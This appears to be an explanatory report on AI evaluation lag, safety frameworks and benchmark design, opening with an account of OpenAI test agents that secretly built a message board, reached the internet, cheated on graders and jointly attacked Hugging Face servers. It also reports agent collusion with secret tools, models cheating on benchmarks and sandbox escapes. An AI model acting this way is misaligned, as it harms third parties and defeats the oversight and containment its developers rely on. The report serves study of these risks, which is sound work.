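In July 2026 OpenAI was putting tens of thousands of AI agents through a very hard cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone and without internet access. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and broke into some of the company's servers.

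The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. This metagaming gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

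In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Their repairs happened to erase it, OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another. OpenAI understood what was happening only after a security alert on 19 July, seven or eight weeks after the first observation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes that the outside investigators, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, concentrated on a single week in July, so the public knows less about May.

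OpenAI also had software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

#### The tests that already existed

Researchers had warned about dangerous groups of agents in 2025, and they had tests by the time of the attack. A team led by Judy Hanwen Shen reported in April 2026 that groups of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone. In May, *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) described two games in which agents could use a secret tool to collude. Agents used the tool when it gave them an advantage, even though the instructions called it unfair and harmful to the other players. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the message board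 that month.

Developers had hardly begun to use multi-agent tests. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, found only two kinds in system cards: a set of basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17–36% of the time. Anyone who had tested those other models singly would have had no reason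 to expect their groups to do so badly.

#### *Aligning AI Teams*

The most detailed study of the problem so far, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It extended the April research and was not a response to the break-in. It compared a single agent with a team of nine made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

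In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445 even with no false alarms. Even a perfect program could treat only 14 of the 28 within the budget. The agents knew both goals and had to choose which to give up.

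Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, where the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from testing a single agent, or even from testing the same team on a different task.

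Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and to try to fix it when they found that it missed patients. In a regression covering all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points. It fell to 4 when the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

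Almost two-thirds of the reduction came from the last item, attempted fixes, so the explanation is less complete than it sounds. Trying to fix a program that misses patients is already a large part of caring about missed patients, so it unsurprisingly predicts the result. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to each run's outcome beforehand, though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap much less clearly in the news task.

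The evidence on remedies is stronger because the researchers tested them by changing the team's instructions and comparing the results. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's files. This brought the sepsis results back into the single agent's range. In the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had an 8-point gap.

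The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom had respectable requests and some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. Teams clearly did worse than single agents on ethics with Opus 4.1, and to some extent with Opus 4.7, but the gaps were smaller with the other models. The researchers note that all the models came from Anthropic.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents cooperated despite orders to work separately. None of these tasks reproduces that, because the agents in the study were told to cooperate and neglected a shared duty. A safety lead might help a software team, but no one could have appointed one in the incident, since the agents weren't supposed to form a group. Zeng and Rudzicz's games come closer, because their agents could choose whether to collude in secret.

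After the break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test covers one important cause of the incident, which was that the agents did not give up. But as OpenAI describes it, the test examines a single model, so it would not show whether an agent that behaves well alone would join 700 others.

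### Why famous cases can't give an average delay

Three of the five cases have usable dates for both the first report and routine testing. The delays are at least 28 months for sycophancy, 12 for emotional reliance and 18 for recognising tests, and their average is a little over 19 months. This average is not a reliable estimate of the typical evaluation lag, because these cases are known mainly because they went wrong or turned out to matter.

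When testers catch a bad behaviour early, the developer fixes it and there is usually little to write about. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and only the one that failed has a long public account of its review. And a behaviour that nobody has noticed yet can't appear on any list.

Suppose models have shown 20 troublesome behaviours. Testers measured 12 of them in one month each. Another five became famous and took an average of 20 months to measure, and the last three are still unmeasured after 40 months. Someone who studied only the famous five would report an average delay of 20 months, but including the first 12 would lower it to 6.6. If testers measured the last three tomorrow, the average for all 20 would be 11.6 months, and if each of those three took ten years in total, it would be 23.6. The famous cases could therefore make the delay look too long or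 too short, and nobody can tell which without knowing about the rest.

A technique's fame also affects the starting date. Once step-by-step prompting had become important, people had a reason to search old forum posts for its first use. Users shared plenty of other prompting tricks in 2020, and nobody has dated the ones that never became important. Searching can only move the first known report earlier, so well-researched cases tend to have longer measured delays than obscure ones.

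It also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers felt that the April update was slightly off, and they were right. But how much weight their feeling deserved at the time depends on how often testers say the same about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI has not published. If they say it often, a company that stopped each time would release far fewer updates.

A fairer estimate would start from a list of risks drawn up before anyone knew which ones would materialise. Researchers could, for example, take every risk named in a 2025 report on groups of agents and record when it appeared and when developers began testing for it. They would have to include risks that never materialised and, as with benchmarks that are still useful, risks that still have no test.

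## What do developers and governments rely on when the tests run out?

Developers and governments rely mainly on people's judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do a junior researcher's job, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its own staff. By the autumn it had let outside evaluators examine its internal data. In the United States, federal agencies had a deadline for setting up classified tests.

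### Tests as upper bounds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking measured capabilities to required safeguards. Under most frameworks, developers use tests to put an upper bound on what a model can do. They name a dangerous capability, such as automating AI research, and look for easier tasks that any model with that capability should manage. A model that fails the easier tasks presumably lacks the dangerous capability too. This saves work, because developers don't have to set a month-long research project for a model that can't finish an afternoon's programming task.

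Suppose 20 out of 100 models could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 would pass a set of short programming tasks. Another 48 would also pass, because the tasks are easier than the job. None of the 32 models that fail can do the job, so a failure is very reassuring. But an evaluator learns very little from a pass, which only raises the estimated chance that a model can do the job from 20% to 29% (20 of the 68 that pass).

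A failure is reassuring only if the evaluator drew out the model's best performance. If two of the 20 capable models fail because of a poor scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work), then 2 of 34 failures, about 6%, are misleading. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one test compared with the standard scaffold. Someone who had seen only the standard result would have set the upper bound far too low.

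### What Anthropic could still rule out in February 2026

Anthropic's tests for biological and other mass-casualty weapons had held up best. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made critical errors that left the participants' protocols unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the next threshold, CBRN-4, but was less sure than it wanted to be, partly because the company had no access to restricted information about who might attempt an attack and what help they would need.

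Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking, and it described all its cyber tests as saturated. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but an exercise counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded (pass@30). Under that rule, a model that solved each exercise on only 15% of its attempts would score over 99%. On another test, CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 66% on single attempts, so "saturated" seems too strong for that one.

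The hardest decision concerned AI research. A model crosses Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher without human help. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. METR's time-horizon suite was close to its ceiling that month, so it couldn't provide a firm upper bound either. Anthropic was also under time pressure and using Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. The company thought the risk from this was small, but acknowledged that a model with bad aims could interfere with its own evaluation.

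#### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job, even with near-future improvements to its scaffold. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that five of the 16 had initially given an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50% within three months. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had in mind a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question.

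The answer options were a bigger weakness, because the lowest was "unlikely". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result as 16 who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended more respondents and more neutral wording, because the survey's title and opening line made clear that Anthropic would use it to decide on the higher safety level. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it did not correct anyone whose misreading made the risk seem lower.

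Staff also disagreed widely about how useful the model was. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity, which ranged from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%. Some of that spread may be real, since people do different work. But a trial METR published in 2025 gave it reason to distrust such estimates. Experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

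METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the months the model had been on sale without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Nobody had those months of experience when Anthropic released the model. METR started its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

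Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, thought Anthropic had chosen the right safety level, but he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that "the system for that has broken down" and that every other developer's system was worse.

The survey mattered less than this criticism suggests, because the higher threshold would have required only a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. After its previous model, Anthropic had promised to write such an argument anyway, to avoid depending on a difficult judgement about capability, and it published one within days of the release. If the 16 respondents had been wrong, little would have changed for this model, but a mistake would matter more for a threshold that required expensive safeguards.

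#### Acting as if a model has crossed the line

OpenAI has made similar precautionary choices. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological risk without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" on its tests below the capability that worries it, to give itself time to prepare.

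Moving up a level of safeguards as a precaution is quick and needs no new test. It works only while the developer has the next level ready and can afford it. A developer that keeps moving up will eventually reach a level for which it has no safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the period before AI sped it up. Measuring pace is now sensible because a company can observe its own pace even after its models have passed every test of research skill. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but it was less confident than before.

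### Substitutes for benchmarks

| Substitute | Time needed | Main cost | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Days | A few hours of staff time | The developer |
| Controlled trial | Months | Paying the participants | Whoever runs the trial |
| Expert forecast | Days or weeks | Experts' time | The forecasters, who usually lack inside information |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | 11 weeks for METR's assessment of Anthropic | Roughly six months of one person's work | The evaluators, subject to the developer's redactions |

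In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to two groups, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. This directly measures how much AI helps people, and it has no maximum score. But it needs people who are willing to work without AI. METR (2026) found in February that programmers increasingly were not and were declining to join its new trial, which probably made its estimate of AI's benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

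Suppose AI cuts working time by 50% for one group of programmers and by 10% for another group of the same size. The true average saving is 30%. If four-fifths of the first group refuse to take part in a trial and everyone in the second group agrees, the trial will report a saving of about 17%. As models improve and become more useful, more of their heaviest users will refuse, so this kind of trial will also become less reliable.

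Forecasts are easier to produce, but they are a poor way to establish the limits of what a model can do today. Cotra's forecast of time horizons for the end of 2026 proved too low within the year, although Cotra works at METR and knows the measure well. Forecasts are more useful for deciding when to start building the next test. Anthropic's survey was also partly a forecast, since respondents judged what Opus 4.6 could do within three months given modest improvements to its tools.

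#### METR inside Anthropic

METR had the best access of any evaluator whose work on AI-driven research is public. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR published the assessment a week after the work ended, much sooner than it could have built a new set of tasks.

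METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, was not the cause.

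The estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold of a doubled pace, because 2 is near the middle of the interval. The answer also depends on whether the doubling counts all of the extra speed or only the part caused by AI. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, it contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

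METR also faced the problem with tests. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and noted that the benchmarks behind the index are increasingly saturated. Most of those benchmarks use tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work. Inside access gave METR many more scores and a lot of context, but no better way to measure capability.

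Access was most valuable for checking what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be above two. A harder benchmark would not have revealed this difference. METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of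 15 July was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

Readers, however, have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check the central estimate without that evidence. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

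METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models. It depends on them for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities evaluators need, including holding no equity in the company. An evaluator with no equity can still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company.

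Anthropic had even more control over some of METR's other work in 2026. It could veto METR's review of the February report and a second review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic redacted neither review. When METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it had 10 business days of access and worked mainly from Anthropic's answers and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the resulting text, although METR approved the final version.

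Anthropic could only redact the November assessment, and METR could disclose that it had done so. This is an improvement because readers at least know that something is missing. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) includes a caution from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. No other group could repeat METR's assessment unless Anthropic invited that group too.

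### What governments use

Harder tests would solve only part of the problem for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they perform in use. The medical models that gave unsafe answers despite strong benchmark results are an example.

US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the leading models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. The need was most obvious in cybersecurity. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Armadin sells attacks by AI agents to test clients' defences, so it benefits if people doubt public benchmarks. But Anthropic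 had complained of the same problem in February, against its own interest.

Testing companies were already building replacement tests. In June the laboratory Irregular released a benchmark that tests whether a model can run code on someone else's machine, gain greater control of it and reach a restricted network. Slater thought the field was still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Realistic tests can also be dangerous themselves, because models increasingly try to break out of the isolated systems evaluators run them in.

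Classified tests have two advantages over a developer's own. A government can use the restricted information about attackers that Anthropic lacked, and developers can't train on questions they have never seen. But outsiders can't check classified tests for mistakes, and outsiders found the first serious faults in SWE-bench Pro. In early November, three months after the deadline, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The public therefore can't judge how good the tests are.

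The EU publishes its requirements but leaves the choice of tests open. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, calls for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It gives examples of suitable methods, from sets of questions to trials of how much a model helps people, but doesn't name a benchmark that every model must take.

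### How to write a testing rule

A rule that names a test is the easiest to enforce, because a developer knows what to run and a regulator can compare the scores. But suppose a 2024 law had banned the sale of any model that scored above 50% on Cybench. By February 2026 it would have banned Opus 4.6, even though the test was meant to rule out danger and a high score is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. If the law had only required companies to report the score, regulators would soon have received nearly the same number from every leading developer. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after 135 days, and few legislatures can amend a law that quickly.

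A duty to use the state of the art doesn't go out of date in this way, but someone has to decide what it requires. Where no available test can rule out a danger, a developer can comply fully and still not know whether its model is safe. Anthropic might have argued to a regulator that its staff survey was the best evidence anyone had on AI R&D-4. METR's review suggests a good reply, which is that adding a lower answer option and more respondents would have taken almost no effort. The duty can therefore still help when the tests have run out, if the regulator has staff who can recognise a weak survey.

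Legislators can also avoid tests altogether and use training compute as a proxy for capability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most demanding category if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for the amount is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the line. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it over the line but hardly change what it could do.

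A developer can work out training compute before training starts, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming on tests. But METR's finding that compute growth did not explain Anthropic's acceleration weakens the case for using compute as a proxy for capability. If developers get more capability from each calculation, models below a fixed compute threshold will become more capable every year. The EU reduces this problem by using compute mainly to decide who has to test, and the European Commission can change the threshold or add a model that falls below it.

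The Commission's AI Office then has to judge whether a developer's tests were good enough. METR, a small non-profit, gives the office technical assistance and has also worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so the regulator and the companies it regulates partly rely on the same organisation.

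## What shortens the delay?

Each remedy for evaluation lag shortens a different part of it. Once someone has described a behaviour, AI tools can produce a usable test of it within days. Evaluators who use better scoring and linked scales need fewer new tests and lose less when they switch tests, although each test takes just as long to build. The time before anyone notices a behaviour has been the hardest part to shorten.

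### Credit beyond a pass

Most tests of AI agents mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that much of what people call saturation comes from this marking rather than from easy tasks. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. The clearest case was ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find, such as an efficient delivery route. With the median human contestant as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten were statistically tied. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but pass/fail marking does not record by how much. The contests' own scores split the same ten models into three groups.

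The score they propose compares a model's result, *J*, with a baseline and with a strong human result:

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Anything worse than the baseline scores 0, and no task can earn more than 3. A run that fails the basic check, for instance because the program gives wrong answers, also scores 0. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it four times as fast:

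| Model's result | Pass/fail | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | Fail | 0.5 |
| 4 times as fast | Pass | 1 |
| 16 times as fast | Pass | 2 |
| 64 times as fast | Pass | 3 |
| 200 times as fast | Pass | 3 |
| 200 times as fast, with wrong answers | Fail | 0 |

Each further fourfold gain adds one point, up to a maximum score of 3. The logarithm keeps a few extreme results from determining the ranking. Under a linear score, 5% of ALE-Bench's tasks supplied 79% of the total, compared with 11% under the logarithmic one. The limit reduces the influence of tasks on which the expert barely improved on the baseline. One task in SWE-fficiency, another test of speeding up code, had an expert gain of only 0.1% and would have made up a third of the total score without the limit.

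Evaluators could instead raise the pass mark, but a mark high enough to separate newer models can be too high to separate older ones. When Dong and colleagues raised ALE-Bench's pass mark to the level of the contest winner, it split the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. The graded score separated the models within both generations.

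A graded score helps only where a task measures something beyond pass or fail. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where the hidden tests either pass or fail. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the graded score separated the leading models less clearly than the existing pass marks did, because the pass marks were not yet saturated.

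Graded scoring is cheap where it applies. Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, changing one or two lines per task to print the measured quantity. The 156 runs cost about $115. On one task, all three leading models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times as fast. The printed numbers also revealed two runs in which a model had cheated. With only three attempts per task, the results are good evidence of differences on particular tasks but weak evidence for an overall ranking.

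Graded scoring therefore lengthens a test's useful life and postpones the next build. It does nothing for a behaviour that has no test.

### Renewing the questions

Dynabench, which Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, was an early attempt to build a test that would remain useful. Volunteers and paid workers wrote questions to fool a current model, and other people checked that the questions were fair. The successful questions went into the next round, against a stronger model. The test therefore gets harder as models improve, but every round requires a lot of human writing. A team working on hate speech needed four rounds to produce about 40,000 examples. Choosing questions because they fool one model can also make a ranking unfair to that model.

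Later projects saved effort by collecting material that people were producing anyway. LiveBench, launched in June 2024, draws on recent sources such as mathematics competitions and news articles. Its makers planned to update it monthly and replace all its questions every six months. The first two updates came about a month apart, in July and August. The next took three months, and the one after that took four, arriving in April 2025.

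LiveCodeBench fell further behind. It dates each programming problem by the contest it came from, so an evaluator can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. According to systems-analysis.ru, the sixth release was still the latest public version on 10 July 2026. Its newest problems date from April 2025. A model trained on data up to the end of 2025 could have seen all of them, so an evaluator would have no newer problems to use.

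Both projects had a sound method and a source of free questions, so they probably lacked people to do the maintenance. Updates also create work for everyone who runs the test. The *LiveBench* page in Inspect Evals, a shared library of tests, warns that a new type of task might break its code. Scores from different releases also aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains that each release keeps the tasks and scoring fixed, which allows fair comparison within that release. Comparing models across releases requires rerunning the older ones while they are still available.

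Renewing a benchmark mainly protects it against contamination, as keeping a test set private does, but can't stop models from getting better at the subject. Renewal can shorten the wait for a usable successor, because each update supplies part of it, but only while someone keeps updating the benchmark.

Existing human institutions may be more dependable. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests extending this approach to law reviews, short-story contests and best-paper awards at conferences. The organisers already pay for new questions and experienced judges. But the samples are tiny. An Olympiad has only six problems, so one lucky solution raises a model's score by about 17 percentage points.

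### Problems nobody has solved

Evaluators can also start with problems far above models' current level. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI collects mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, choosing ones for which a program can check a solution. Models can't have memorised the answers, because nobody has them. First Proof, which a group of mathematicians released in February 2026, instead used ten questions from the group's own unpublished research. The mathematicians already had the answers and kept them encrypted for about a week while others tried the questions.

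A test of this kind can exist before the capability does, so there is no delay between them. When a model solves an open problem, the solution also shows unusually clearly that the capability had arrived by that date. The arrival date is normally the hardest one to establish.

The drawback is that a problem is no longer a reliable test once its solution is public, because later models may have trained on it. Problems that every model has failed can stay in the set. If models solve three problems every three months from a set of 20, its makers need 12 new ones a year to keep it the same size. Models also become harder to compare. If one model solves two problems in March and another solves two different ones in September, nobody can say which model is better, because the second never had a fair chance at the first two.

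Epoch AI accepts that open mathematics problems may not suit a simple percentage score, and values each solution as a case study. That seems right for learning whether models can do original mathematics at all, but it would be little help to a buyer choosing between two models. A model's failure on an open problem is also almost no evidence about its ordinary ability.

Suitable problems are also hard to find. Epoch AI describes older reasoning tests as using text-only tasks that were easy to grade, took experts a few hours, and were ones where experts beat the models. Test builders now have to give up at least one of these properties, which usually takes more time and money. But some tests were still inexpensive to build in May 2026. Staff at Epoch AI photographed the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best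 models scored around 40%, although people could apparently do the whole task in under half an hour. Where models still have an obvious weakness, one person may be able to build a test in a week.

### Joining old tests to new ones

Every new version of a test makes progress harder to follow. Dong and colleagues examined the documents that seven developers published with 57 leading models between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of each document's results on agent tests were comparable with those for the developer's previous leading model, because the benchmark, its version or the software around it had changed. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that forecasting also becomes harder, because nobody can predict scores on tests that don't exist yet.

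The usual solution in education is item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI launched in 2025, applies the idea to models and whole benchmarks. Its formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

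*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In this invented example *a* is 0.1, the old test has a difficulty of 110 and the new one 150:

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | Not run | 120 |
| B | 95% | 27% | 140 |
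| C | Not run | 73% | 160 |

Models A and C have the same score, but A took only the old test and C took only the new one. Model B took both, and it did much better than A on the old test and much worse than C on the new one, which puts C 40 points above A on the shared scale. Evaluators can now stop running the old test without losing A's place on the scale, because A's score stays in the data. The real index uses many models and benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a single model like B.

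The link is poor when it relies on scores near a test's ceiling. On the old test, a score of 93% would put B at about 136 and a score of 97% would put it at about 145. On the new test, the same four-point difference, from 25% to 29%, moves B by only two points. Evaluators should therefore run the old and new tests side by side before scores on the old one get close to the ceiling. They don't have to rerun every old model. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder newer half, and found that rerunning three reference agents linked the halves almost as accurately as rerunning all the old models.

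Linking the scales of old and new tests should mainly shorten the interval between a usable test and its routine use. Developers keep using old tests partly because they have years of scores on them, and linking keeps those scores useful after a switch. In Arthur's terms, the new technology gains some of the benefit of the old one's 40 users.

The index's main weakness is that it gives each model a single capability value, so the position of a model trained heavily on programming depends on how many programming tests are in the data. The formula also fixes the size of the units, which leaves the index open to Lewis's objection that equal steps on a scale need not be equal improvements. People nevertheless draw large conclusions from the slope. METR used a version of the index to estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating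 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress.

Changing the tests can alter the estimated rate of progress even when the models stay the same. METR's January 2026 extension of its task suite raised the estimated growth in time horizons since 2023 from about 4.6 times a year to 6.9 times. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, described the faster estimates as the most relevant news in it for people who follow AI, but the models were the same. METR (2026) published the data for both versions, so readers can at least check how much of a change in the estimates came from the tasks.

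### Tests written by AI

If models could design good tests, AI might speed up evaluation as it does other work. But when Kinniment and colleagues had models try, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

METR did, however, rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. The bar was presumably lower than the one METR would want for its own work. It is hard to predict when models will get much further, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

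Models do much better when a person supplies the idea. In late 2025, Anthropic released two free tools that work this way. To use Petri, a researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether a model will help a user hide a mistake from an employer. One AI model then plays the user and invents the emails or tools that the situation needs, and another scores the conversations. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, generates many situations that might provoke it and measures how often it occurs. Anthropic used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours in a few days. The best AI judge's scores for 40 conversations had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

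Bloom's result differs from METR's partly because the person using Bloom has already decided what is worth measuring and what would count as an example of it, whereas METR left those decisions to the models. So AI can shorten the time between the first report of a behaviour and the first usable test, but it doesn't yet help much in deciding which test to build.

In the invented spreadsheet case, a tool like Bloom might cut the eight months of test building to a week or two. The evaluation lag would fall only from 23 months to about 15, because noticing the false figures and adopting the test would take as long as before. Checking a quickly built test also takes more than a few days. Artificial situations may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and a judge from the same family as the tested model may share its blind spots.

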